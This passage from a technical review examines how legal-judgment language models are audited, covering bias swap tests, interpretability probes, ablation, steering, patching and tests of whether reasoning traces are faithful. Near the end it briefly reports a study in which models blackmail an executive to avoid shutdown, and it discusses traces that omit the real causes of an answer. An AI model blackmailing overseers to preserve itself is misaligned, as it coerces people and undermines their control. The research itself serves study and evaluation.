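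|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge | Robbery | 0.19 | 0.22 | 81.4% |
| lawyer | Robbery | 0.13 | – | 82.6% |
| policeman | Robbery | 0.16 | 0.20 | 84.2% |
| volunteer | Not mentioned | – | 0.06 | 84.0% |
| programmer | Not mentioned | 0.20 | 0.22 | 82.9% |

The ratio barely changed, and it was higher for the volunteer, where SaulLM failed to name the crime, than for the judge, where it succeeded. One reason is that the scoring rule counts the occupation's joint effect with "belongings" as legitimate, because the occupation is labelled only "irrelevant". Chen and colleagues cite the fall in this joint effect, from 0.22 for a judge to 0.06 for a volunteer, as evidence of occupational bias, but their ratio counts it as a loss of legitimate reasoning.

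Labelling the occupation forbidden would correct the rule but lower the judge's ratio by only about five percentage points, because the joint effect is 0.22 out of a total strength of roughly 5. An auditor looking for bias would learn more from the total strength of all interactions that contain the occupation, reported separately.

The effects also don't explain why the answer changed. SaulLM answered "Not mentioned" only for the programmer, but the effects are almost the same for a programmer as for a judge, and the occupation alone has a stronger effect for a programmer than for a lawyer. Chen and colleagues analysed only the score for "Robbery", while the answer also depends on the probability of "Not mentioned". An auditor could instead measure effects on the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the first token of "Robbery" to that of "Not mentioned". A positive effect would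 then favour "Robbery", and a negative one "Not mentioned".

The swaps give a rough idea of how stable the extracted effects are. With AND interactions alone, changing the occupation should not alter the effect of "robbed", because that effect compares two versions that both hide the occupation. But in the published results, the effect of "robbed" varied from 1.54 to 1.62, and that of "a day's work" from 0.55 to 0.67. The procedure may have divided the scores differently between AND and OR interactions each time. The four listed occupation effects differ by no more than this variation, so they are weak evidence that SaulLM treats those jobs differently. The fall from 0.22 to 0.06 is somewhat larger.

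The changed answers are stronger evidence, but they may not reflect prejudice about victims. The three occupations that kept the answer "Robbery" all relate to the law, and a word such as "judge" might make the model more likely to continue with a legal term. An auditor could test this by editing the case so that the victim is a volunteer who walks home past a courthouse. If SaulLM then answered "Robbery", the legal word would be the more likely cause.

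BAI-Law's ratio ranged from 78.9% for a judge to 87.1% for a policeman, a wider spread than SaulLM's, yet the model answered "robbery" for all five occupations. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's identity can change the verdict.

Other cases vary the defendant's occupation. In a fraud case, "telephone service" added 1.01 to SaulLM's score for fraud, nearly as much as the 1.13 for "tricked". SaulLM still answered "fraud" when the defendant was a volunteer. In a theft case, replacing a lawyer with a programmer changed SaulLM's answer from "larceny" to "theft". These are two names for much the same offence, so a simple count of changed answers would include this harmless change.

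### Emotive and incidental words

In the punch case, "dissatisfaction" added 0.30 to SaulLM's score for assault and "anger" added 0.07, while "threw a punch" added 0.79. The ratio was 76.9% for SaulLM and 77.0% for BAI-Law, far above the 40% expected if each single phrase had the same effect. Both models relied mainly on the acts and their result.

In three other cases with emotive words, the ratio ranged from 32.6% to 87.1%, partly because the number of phrases labeled relevant differed. The case with the highest ratio, an attack with a kitchen knife, had three relevant phrases. A fraud case where SaulLM's ratio was 35.3% had only two, "defraud" and "money". If each phrase acted alone and had the same effect, the ratio would be 30% in the knife case and 20% in the fraud case. Still, "driven by greed" added 0.53 to SaulLM's score for fraud, about half as much as "defraud" did.

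The lowest ratio, 32.6%, was BAI-Law's in a case where Andy uses Bob's phone to transfer Bob's money. The phrase translated as "greed" added 1.17 to the score for theft, more than three times the strongest legitimate effect. But BAI-Law read the Chinese text, where the phrase means "desire to steal". This almost names the charge and describes an intention relevant to theft, so the large effect is weak evidence that emotive language misled the model.

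A clearer example comes from the robbery case, where "a day's work" added 0.67 to SaulLM's score when the victim was a judge, while "holding a knife" added about 0.4. No lawyer would treat finishing work as a reason to find a robbery. Masking could have produced some of this effect, because hiding the phrase leaves "after finishing" without an object, and the broken sentence might itself lower the score.

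### Changing identities in many cases

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran swap tests on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's occupation and the judge's age. For each one, they wrote alternative statements, such as "Defendant is male" and "Defendant is female", and kept the rest of the case the same. They left out crimes where the law makes a characteristic relevant, such as bribery when they varied the defendant's occupation. This produced 177,100 versions, and they told 16 models to act as a Chinese judge and give a sentence for each version.

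Hu and colleagues ran 15 of the models at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. A swap changed the output in 7.5% to 58.8% of cases, depending on the model, and in less than 22% of cases for 13 of the models. These figures overstate the effect of the swaps, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts even at this setting, and Hu and colleagues do not subtract that variation.

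The researchers then used regression to look for consistent bias, comparing sentence lengths between versions of the same case. Most of the statistically significant effects changed the sentence by about 1% to 14%. With 96 comparisons per model, about ten would pass the study's looser significance threshold by chance. Each model had between 12 and 39 that passed, and chance was an unlikely explanation for all but one model. The biases were thus real but usually small compared with the models' overall errors. On average, the models' sentences differed from the courts' by more than five years.

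The direction of the bias varied between models. Hu and colleagues' coefficients show that at least six models gave women longer sentences than men, by up to 11%, and at least three gave them shorter ones, by up to 4%. This contradicts their statement that models generally treated women more leniently when gender had a significant effect. An average over all models would hide much of the bias.

The victim's occupation, the factor closest to the robbery case, had little effect. In three models, describing the victim as unemployed instead of as a worker changed the sentence by 2% to 4%. One of the largest effects came from the judge's wealth, which courts would never consider. A small model, LFM 7B, gave sentences about 40% shorter when the text described the judge as penniless instead of having a million yuan in savings.

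The regression measured sentence length, so these results do not show how often an irrelevant characteristic changes the charge. The models date from January 2024 to January 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested somewhat newer models on a case where the defendant embezzles from patients. Four models gave usable answers. When the defendant was a doctor instead of a receptionist, the average sentence changed by between −0.27 and +1.07 years. This is weak evidence of bias because it comes from one case with ten runs per version. There can also be a legitimate reason for a longer sentence, since a doctor who steals from patients may be abusing a greater position of trust.

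*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports effects in log-odds, the unit behind the legal audit's scores. Adding information about race and gender to written scenarios shifted responses, in either direction, by an average of 1.34 for a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. The study measured how positive the responses were, not which charge a model named. Whether a shift changes a verdict depends on the starting probability as well as the size of the shift. A shift of −1.34 lowers a probability of 50% to 21%, which would reverse a yes-or-no answer, but lowers 99% only to 96%.

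### Adding facts that should not matter

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested emotional language on a larger scale, in simulated jury trials. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then acted as jurors with different backgrounds and political views, making 432,000 decisions. They judged each case with and without an emotional statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant.

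Depending on the model, the statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged. The others became more lenient or more severe. For Claude Opus 4.6, the statement made 8% of verdicts more lenient and 14% more severe. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, but no model's average changed by more than about 0.6 points on a severity scale from 0 to 15.

Not all of these changes are errors, because many statements also claimed a justification, such as self-defence, which a juror should consider. Wu also chose cases with uncertain verdicts, which a small influence could change more easily than the verdicts in the legal audit's straightforward cases. A third version of each statement, with the same claims in neutral language, would separate the effect of the emotion from that of the legal argument.

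*OpenExempt* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which every added fact is legally immaterial. It tests whether models can identify which property a debtor can protect from creditors, and compares each altered case with a version without distractions. Some of the added facts describe property the debtor does not own. These facts resemble the one in the shovel case, because the model has to identify that they concern the wrong person or thing.

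Even text with no connection to the law can affect a model's results. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a test that placed legal multiple-choice questions between blocks of scenic description. The added text changed the ranking of three OpenAI models, and the same alterations sometimes moved their results in opposite directions. The researchers expect seemingly relevant facts to cause more trouble than scenery.

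None of these studies measures how often a co-defendant's acts change a defendant's charge. The evidence for that error is still a handful of audited cases, most of which ended in the correct charge.

### Using swap tests and audits together

A swap test measures how the verdict changes on ordinary text, and researchers can repeat it in thousands of cases. But it covers only the details that someone thought to change. An audit tests every combination of the ten chosen phrases, so it can reveal an unexpected influence, such as "a day's work". Researchers can then remove or replace that detail in many other cases to see whether it matters there too.

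Swaps can also miss an influence that both alternatives share. "A judge" and "a programmer" added 0.19 and 0.20 to SaulLM's score for "Robbery", so swapping them would change this part of the score by only 0.01. The audit detects the shared influence because it compares each occupation with a masked phrase.

When swapping the victim's occupation changes the score, an audit can show which combinations of phrases are responsible. If the auditor uses only AND interactions and hides both occupations in the same way, the judge and volunteer versions are identical whenever the occupation is hidden. Effects that do not include the occupation are therefore the same in both cases, and the whole difference between the two full-case scores comes from the effects that include it. The auditor could see, for example, whether the victim's job mattered by itself or mainly together with "belongings".

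Disagreements between the two methods are also useful. If a swap changes the verdict but hardly changes the effects, as with the programmer, the auditor should examine the competing answer. A phrase can also have a clear effect even when no swap changes the verdict. "A judge" added 0.29 to BAI-Law's score for "robbery", but the model gave the same answer for all five occupations. It may have favoured that answer by a wide margin, and the same influence could still decide a closer case.

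Both methods need controls. Besides testing harmless paraphrases, researchers should run the unchanged text several times to see how often the verdict varies by chance. They should also change facts that ought to matter, since a model that ignored every change would pass a test made up only of irrelevant ones. The test suite in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) includes both changes that preserve the legal meaning and changes that alter it.

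A large test for the error in the shovel case could use cases where the defendants clearly acted separately. One version would make the co-defendant's act more serious, which should leave the defendant's charge unchanged. Another would make the defendant's own act more serious by the same amount, which should change the charge. If the model changed the charge about equally often in both versions, it would not be distinguishing between the two people.

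## Finding legal concepts and influential components inside the network

Swapping Andy's and Bob's acts in the shovel case can show that a model confuses the two men, but not whether the network failed to retain who held the shovel or retained that information without using it to reach the verdict. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, or alter them and see whether the verdict changes.

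### Detecting legal factors

Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 of CATO's legal factors. Real trade-secret cases usually contain several factors at once, so they used short artificial passages that each express one. Tencent's model Hy3 wrote the passages, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled them against the 26 definitions, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 settled the disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. Human checkers labelled 220 of them without seeing the models' labels and agreed on 217.

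The researchers gave the passages to three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. They recorded the activations about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each network, and averaged them over the tokens of a passage to get one vector per layer. For each factor, they then trained a linear probe on about half of the passages:

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers in the vector. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b but does not change the language model.

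Zhang and Ashley measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random passage with the factor higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the passages left out of training, the best layer's AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model.

This near-perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words, without a language model, also scored close to 1. The passages contain stock phrases. For example, three of the four printed examples of a plaintiff who took no security measures mention a shared drive "with no access controls". A probe could succeed by detecting such a phrase in the activations, even if the network had no general concept of failing to protect a secret. The same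 procedure generated the training and test passages, so the test results don't rule this out.

### Narrowing a factor down to one feature

A probe can draw on thousands of numbers at once, which makes it hard to inspect. Zhang and Ashley therefore also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that other researchers had already trained on each model's activations. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

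x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, each z is that feature's strength on the current token, and c is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows only a few features to be active at a time. For Qwen3-8B, at most 100 of 65,536 features are active on any token. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one recognisable concept.

For each factor, the researchers picked the feature that best separated the training passages. At the best layer, a single feature had an AUC of 0.86 to 1.00. At the middle layer, the average over all factors was about 0.95 in each model, and five features together reached almost 0.99. Five random features scored 0.53 to 0.58, but they are a weak baseline because the random draws included features that were never active. Comparing each feature with the single most predictive word would be a fairer test.

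An AUC of 0.96, about the median for one feature, can still mean many false alarms. For example, a detector with that AUC could find 90% of the passages that contain a factor and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Each factor appears in roughly 135 of the almost 4,000 passages in the test set, so about three-quarters of the detector's flags would be wrong.

The choice of features was fairly stable. Zhang and Ashley resampled the training passages for Qwen3-8B three times and compared the resulting sets of five features, dividing the number of features two sets shared by the number of distinct features in the two combined. For 22 of the 26 factors, the average was at least 0.6, which roughly means four of the five features usually stayed the same. For the other four, only eight or nine different features appeared across ten further rounds.

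Sparse autoencoders may not be the best tool for detecting a concept that researchers have specified in advance. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large evaluations in which simple methods did at least as well. One reason is that the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information from the original activations. Peng and colleagues argue that the features are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, a legal auditor could list the features that best predict when a model names the wrong charge, then check whether any correspond to a victim's occupation or a co-defendant's weapon.

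### Possible and actual reverse engineering

CATO has separate legal factors for possible reverse engineering (F16) and actual reverse engineering by the defendant (F25). In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 in layer 7 was the best single feature for both, with an AUC of 0.958 for F16 and 0.951 for F25. This suggests that it responds to the general topic of reverse engineering rather than to either specific factor.

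A feature can score this high without telling the two factors apart. F16 passages make up only about 3% to 4% of the passages that an F25 detector has to reject. A feature that ranked F25 passages above everything except F16 passages, and ordered those two groups randomly relative to each other, would still have an AUC of about 0.98.

The same arithmetic gives a better result for the full probes. An overall AUC of at least 0.998 for F25 means that a probe ranked F25 passages above F16 passages more than 90% of the time. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished the two kinds of passage, though this may have been only the difference between "could take apart" and "took apart".

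Zhang and Ashley propose tests using passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording similar, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. A similar test for F25 could use two passages. The first would say that the defendant's engineers took the product apart and recovered the formula while the plaintiff's engineers designed its packaging. The second would swap the plaintiff and the defendant. Both passages show that reverse engineering is possible, but only the first contains F25. Because they have the same words and almost the same word pairs, a word-count classifier could only guess which one contains it.

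*How Post-Training Shapes Legal Representations*, a 2026 forum post, describes probes for five constitutional principles, including free expression and due process, in 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each principle drove the court's opinion, and the probes predicted these scores from a model's activations at the end of the prompt. In most models trained to follow instructions, the probes beat more than 99% of probes fitted to shuffled scores. In Gemma 2 27B, the components most closely linked to the principles drew mainly on words other than obvious ones such as "speech" and "press".

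This is some evidence that the models do more than match keywords, but 49 cases is a small sample for vectors with thousands of numbers. The cases are also famous, so a model may recognise *Roe v. Wade* from its facts and recall what commentators have written about it. Models without instruction training usually failed the same test, whereas Zhang and Ashley found every factor in such models. The difference may come from the method, since a model that only continues text is unlikely to encode an overall assessment of the case at the prompt's last token.

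### Switching off neurons

Probes alone cannot show that a verdict depends on the detected information. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked for this dependence in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* by switching off neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up a network's activations. They tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law (LexEval), US law (CaseHOLD, part of LexGLUE) and Swiss law (LEXam). For comparison, they also tested the models on mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation.

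Switching off each neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated its importance:

Aᵢ = hᵢ · ∂P(y | x) / ∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation, and P(y | x) is the probability of the target answer y to question x. The derivative is the rate at which this probability changes with the activation. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the rate is 0.03, setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability by an estimated 0.06. This estimate assumes that the rate is constant between the neuron's current activation and zero, which is often untrue.

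Onami and colleagues averaged these scores over training questions, switched off the top 0.5% of neurons (1,305 to 9,338, depending on the model) and tested the model on new questions. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows accuracy for three of the seven models.

| Model | Law | Unaltered | Top 0.5% off | Random 0.5% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
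| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 64.5% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | US | 67.8% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Swiss | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Chinese | 28.5% | 0.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | US | 47.3% | 7.2% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Swiss | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 25.0% | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 53.4% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swiss | 35.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

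Across the seven models, accuracy on the legal tests fell to 7.2% or less in 20 of 21 combinations of model and test. The selected neurons clearly matter for answering correctly, but judging by the numbers, they seem to do something other than legal reasoning.

Loss of legal knowledge alone would not explain so large a drop. CaseHOLD has five options per question, so a model with no legal knowledge that still picked an option would get about 20% right. An accuracy near zero suggests that the altered models mostly stopped giving answers the scoring program could recognise. The attribution formula could easily select neurons with that effect, since a neuron that raises the probability of any answer letter also raises the probability of the correct one.

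The random control supports the same explanation. Onami and colleagues write that random suppression left performance almost identical, but it changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points in 12 of the 21 legal combinations, and accuracy rose in ten of those 12. Random suppression is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of Swiss law, but it could plausibly change how the model words its answers, and so how many the program accepts. This explanation is more likely because the unaltered Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on a physical-reasoning test with two options per question, where guessing would give 50%.

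Some neurons scored high for only one test. In three models, switching off one test's neurons mostly left the other tests intact. In the other four, it often disabled several tests. The effect became more specific after Onami and colleagues excluded the neurons that ranked in the top 0.5% for all seven tests. Llama-3.1-8B had 2,055 such neurons, and GPT-OSS-20B had none.

The three legal tests also shared relatively many neurons in five of the models, and in three, suppressing the neurons for one legal test had a weak tendency to harm performance on the others. Onami and colleagues interpret this as a sign of legal components that span jurisdictions. But in four models, the legal tests also overlapped substantially with the medical and physical-reasoning tests, which are multiple-choice too, unlike the mathematics and translation tests. A shared answer format could therefore explain much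 of the overlap, although GPT-OSS-20B does not fit this pattern, because its legal neurons overlapped with those for mathematics and medicine.

Onami and colleagues used only multiple-choice legal questions because there is no agreed way to grade open answers. They could still distinguish legal errors from formatting failures by comparing only the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, which gives an answer even when the model's text is unusable. If accuracy then fell to chance on legal questions but stayed high on medical questions in the same format, that would be much better evidence of legal neurons.

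### Steering a judgment

Instead of removing activity, researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs, to push its answer one way. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tried this on moral judgments in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 284 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "Stealing to save lives is" and "Stealing for personal gain is".

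For each pair, they subtracted one sentence's activations at the last token from the other's and scaled the difference to a standard length. While the model processed the first sentence, they added a multiple of this direction at the last token in ten layers. They then measured the change in a margin:

m = logit(permissive word) − logit(restrictive word)

A logit is the raw score the network gives a token before converting it to a probability. When m rises by 1, the probability of a word such as "acceptable" relative to one such as "wrong" grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

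Liga and Yu counted a success if the margin moved in the expected direction by more than 0.078, a threshold larger than 95% of the shifts on neutral sentences. At the best strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) passed. When they instead nudged five neurons in each of two late layers, all 284 pairs "flipped", and reversing the nudge reversed the effect.

Those flips required only a small shift toward the permissive answer. For individual neurons, Liga and Yu halved the threshold to 0.039, so the relative probability of the permissive word had to rise by only about 4%. The unsteered model already preferred the permissive answer in 253 of the 284 pairs, so most of the flips cannot be changes from "wrong" to "acceptable". The researchers had also tested each neuron beforehand and nudged it in the direction that raised the margin. One of the two layers was the network's last, where a nudge may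 promote a word without changing the underlying assessment.

Liga and Yu acknowledge that they chose the best strength using the same pairs on which they report results, and they leave a control with random directions to later work. Their study shows that a few neurons can slightly shift the model's choice of word. It doesn't identify what the model's moral judgment depends on, and none of the sentences requires a legal judgment.

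The Supreme Court study tried steering on legal opinions written by Gemma 2 27B, with erratic results. Adding the direction for a principle, at a tenth of the activations' usual size, made the opinion cite that principle in 11 of 25 cases where it had been absent, but lowered its rank in four. Subtracting the direction removed the principle in five cases and made it more prominent in seven. In *Roe v. Wade*, free expression appeared in the opinion whether the direction was added or subtracted. At half the usual size or more, the output became gibberish.

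A direction that predicts a concept well can still be poor for controlling it. The network may use a different direction that is correlated with the probe's, or the change made along the probe's direction may be so large that it disrupts everything else. Results from medicine are more encouraging. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle layers, and that altering it there changed predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. The same experiment on a defendant's gender or a victim's occupation would test directly whether that information affects the charge the model predicts.

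### Patching one case into another

Activation patching copies activations from one text into another, so the researcher does not have to guess a direction. Suppose that in a second version of the shovel case, Andy kills Charlie with the shovel instead of Bob doing so, which changes the correct charge for Andy from assault to murder. The researcher runs the model on both versions and subtracts its score for "murder" from its score for "assault" as Andy's charge. With invented numbers, the difference might be 3 in the original and −1 in the altered version.

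The researcher then runs the altered version again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token, such as the name of the person holding the shovel, with the activation from the original. If the difference rises from −1 to 2, the patch has restored three of the four points that separate the versions. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the network keeps the information about who used the shovel and when it reaches the verdict. If no patch at the name changes the difference, the model probably isn't using the attacker's identity. The two names should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

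If a patch restores the answer, the copied information is enough to change that answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the complementary test, which copies altered or zeroed activations into a normal run to see whether the answer depends on the original ones. The two tests can give different results when a network has backup routes, because removing one route then changes little. Testing each component takes a separate run, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients much as Onami and colleagues did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confirming the most promising estimates with exact patching.

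Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patching and a related method on small logic problems, which resemble a legal rule with its facts. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, C is defined as "not A or not B", and the model must work out C. Changing B to true reverses the answer. In four models, the facts mainly influenced the answer in the early layers, the rule in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. The order was the same when the rule came before the facts in the prompt.

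Information also gathered at the tokens that end each part of the prompt, such as the truth value that completes a fact. The researchers analysed only pairs where the model got both versions right, which were between 35% and 77% of pairs when the facts came first, so the staged pattern describes successful reasoning. Failures matter at least as much for a legal audit, because a fault may lie in the step that connects a fact to the right person.

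The Supreme Court study also offers the closest legal example of patching, but it copied activations between models instead of between cases. It gave models without instruction training activations from their trained counterparts to make them identify the right principles. This clearly worked only for Gemma 2 27B. A patched Qwen2.5 7B named the targeted principles in 10 of 12 cases, but its trained counterpart named them in only 7, so the patch did more than restore the trained model's behaviour. The other patched models mostly produced incoherent text.

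Circuit tracing aims for a fuller account, a graph of how information travels from the input to the answer. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, researchers first replace some of the network's components with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a component does to its input. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of a link from a source s to a target t as:

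A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is how active the source is, and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target. The graph for a robbery might show that features for a threat and for taking property both contribute to the word "robbery".

To make the contributions add up, the method freezes the network's attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens each token takes information from. The graph can therefore show that information about the shovel reached Andy's charge, but not why the network connected the shovel with Andy. This limitation matters in cases with several defendants. The graph also describes a simplified replacement for the model, so researchers need to confirm important links by patching the original.

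### How the answer format can change a judgment

The neuron study suggested that parts of a network can affect how a model answers more than what it concludes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) investigated this separation in models that grade text, because the same model can give inconsistent grades when the required format changes. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

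Feldhus and colleagues traced the connections that mattered in five models on five non-legal tasks, including grammar, sentence similarity and product-style reviews. For each task, they compared the connections behind a 1-to-5 rating with those behind a label such as "Yes" or "No". Both formats shared a set of components in the middle and late layers, which the researchers call the Latent Evaluator. Other components, mostly near the output, were specific to one format. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference between a good and a bad rating.

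One experiment tested whether the shared part carried the judgment by copying its activations from a prompt that deserved five stars into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. But across all the models, the answer changed more than half the time in only 7 of 24 combinations.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the format-specific components. Their other tests support this, since changing a single direction in the shared part could still change the output. They acknowledge that a transfer could also fail because the supposedly shared activations were specific to the rating format. The evidence for one common judgment is therefore strong in Qwen2.5-7B and more mixed in other models.

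Transfers did especially badly on a task with three possible labels, where four of the five models changed their answer less than 5% of the time. Choosing a criminal charge involves far more than three labels, so a model's assessment of the facts may affect its answer even less directly. This is a reason to ask for the same judgment in several formats, such as naming the charge, answering yes or no to each possible charge, and rating the strength of the case for each. If the verdict depends on the format, an explanation of one answer may partly describe how the model produces answers in that format. The legal audit also has this weakness, because it always asked for a charge in one word.

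### What it would take to show that a model uses a legal concept

*Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?*, a post on the University of Bristol's legal research blog, argues that good benchmark scores are not enough and that courts need a robust causal theory of how a model reaches an interpretation. Existing studies fall far short of that standard, but their methods can be combined into a sequence of tests for a single legal concept, such as actual reverse engineering.

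A probe must first detect the concept in the model's activations on new passages by different writers, and do so more accurately than a word-count classifier. Zhang and Ashley have shown that a probe can detect concepts in activations on artificial passages, but not that it outperforms word counts.

Next, the probe must follow the legal definition on hard pairs of examples. It should respond when the defendant's engineers took the product apart but not when the plaintiff's did, and its output should stay the same when only the wording changes. Lawyers should write and label these pairs, because deciding when the legal answer changes requires legal judgment.

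Finally, changing the concept inside the network must change the verdict as the law requires. Taking apart a lawfully bought product is generally a legal way to learn a secret, so copying the relevant activations from the version about the defendant's engineers into the version about the plaintiff's engineers should lower the model's score for a finding against the defendant. Making a random change of the same size, or copying the same activations into a dispute about unpaid rent, should have little effect. The result should also hold when the model gives its verdict in a different format.

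Developers can work out what to repair by finding where a model fails. If no probe can detect whose engineers took the product apart, the network may never have worked it out, and it may need training on who did what. If a probe can detect this but patching the information leaves the verdict unchanged, the network has the fact and does not use it. More training in recognising the fact would then do little good, because the network fails at applying the fact to the verdict.

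## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the verdict

Most people can't alter a model's activations, but they can read its reasoning trace. In the shovel case, the model might write that Andy chased and bit Charlie, that biting someone is an assault, and that Andy is therefore guilty of assault. A lawyer could accept every step, but the words "with a shovel" in the original account can raise the score for assault even if they never appear in the trace.

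In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list conditions for a reasoning trace to explain an answer. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on those steps rather than on a hidden factor, and the trace must include every important cause. They also list sound reasoning as a condition, but concede that a model can reason incorrectly, and an accurate trace would then be unsound too.

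### Four ways to test a trace

The simplest test is to stop the model partway through its trace and make it give a verdict. If the early verdict always matches the final one, the rest of the trace probably made little difference. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this kind run at Anthropic. The trace strongly affected the models' answers in some tasks and had little effect in others, and larger models produced less faithful traces on most tasks.

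A researcher can also delete a sentence from the reasoning trace and check whether the later text or the verdict changes. As with masking, the weakness is that the edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write.

Resampling avoids the unnatural text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning, then compared their answers with those from continuations that included the original sentence:

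importance = Σ p(a) · log [ p(a) / q(a) ], summed over every answer a

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. For example, if 50% of verdicts were "guilty" without the sentence and 80% with it, the sentence's importance would be about 0.22. If the two shares were equal, it would be zero.

Even after resampling, the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. They studied a fictional office scenario in which models blackmail an executive who plans to shut them down. Sentences that gave the model's survival as a reason were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. A legal ground in a trace could have just as little effect on the verdict.

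The last test is to add a remark to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B and the trace does not mention the professor, the trace has omitted a cause of the change.

### Ninety-two invented criminal cases

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied resampling, deletion and early verdicts to criminal cases. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 92 cases, each with a defendant, a charge and an indictment containing ambiguous evidence. A model acting as a judge's assistant then wrote a reasoning trace and answered "guilty" or "innocent". The researchers sampled ten traces per case and labelled a case ambiguous if three to seven of the verdicts were "guilty". Most of their analysis concerns the 18 ambiguous cases.

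Researchers resampled the reasoning traces of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Replacing some sentences hardly affected the verdict, while replacing others changed the share of matching verdicts by 40 to 100 percentage points. The influential sentences mostly recalled facts. In mathematics, Bogdan and colleagues had found that sentences about planning or backtracking mattered most.

JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs a plan, whereas a legal judgment needs a broad survey of the facts. That is plausible, but many sentences in their traces recalled facts, so these could dominate the list of influential sentences just because they are common. Comparing the average influence of each type of sentence would settle whether this is the reason.

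Influential sentences tended to receive more attention from later tokens, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.23), so attention accounted for only about 5% of the variation in influence. Most attention went to recent sentences, whether or not they were influential.

### The cocaine case

In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment, and prosecutors charge Brooks with possession with intent to distribute. Having more than 28 grams creates a rebuttable presumption of that intent, so a court would infer it unless other evidence suggested otherwise. Brooks claims to have bought in bulk for a discount and to use 3 to 4 grams a day, which would make the cocaine about two weeks' supply.

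The researchers inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of a trace by an eight-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and calculated its leaning:

leaning = logit(innocent) − logit(guilty)

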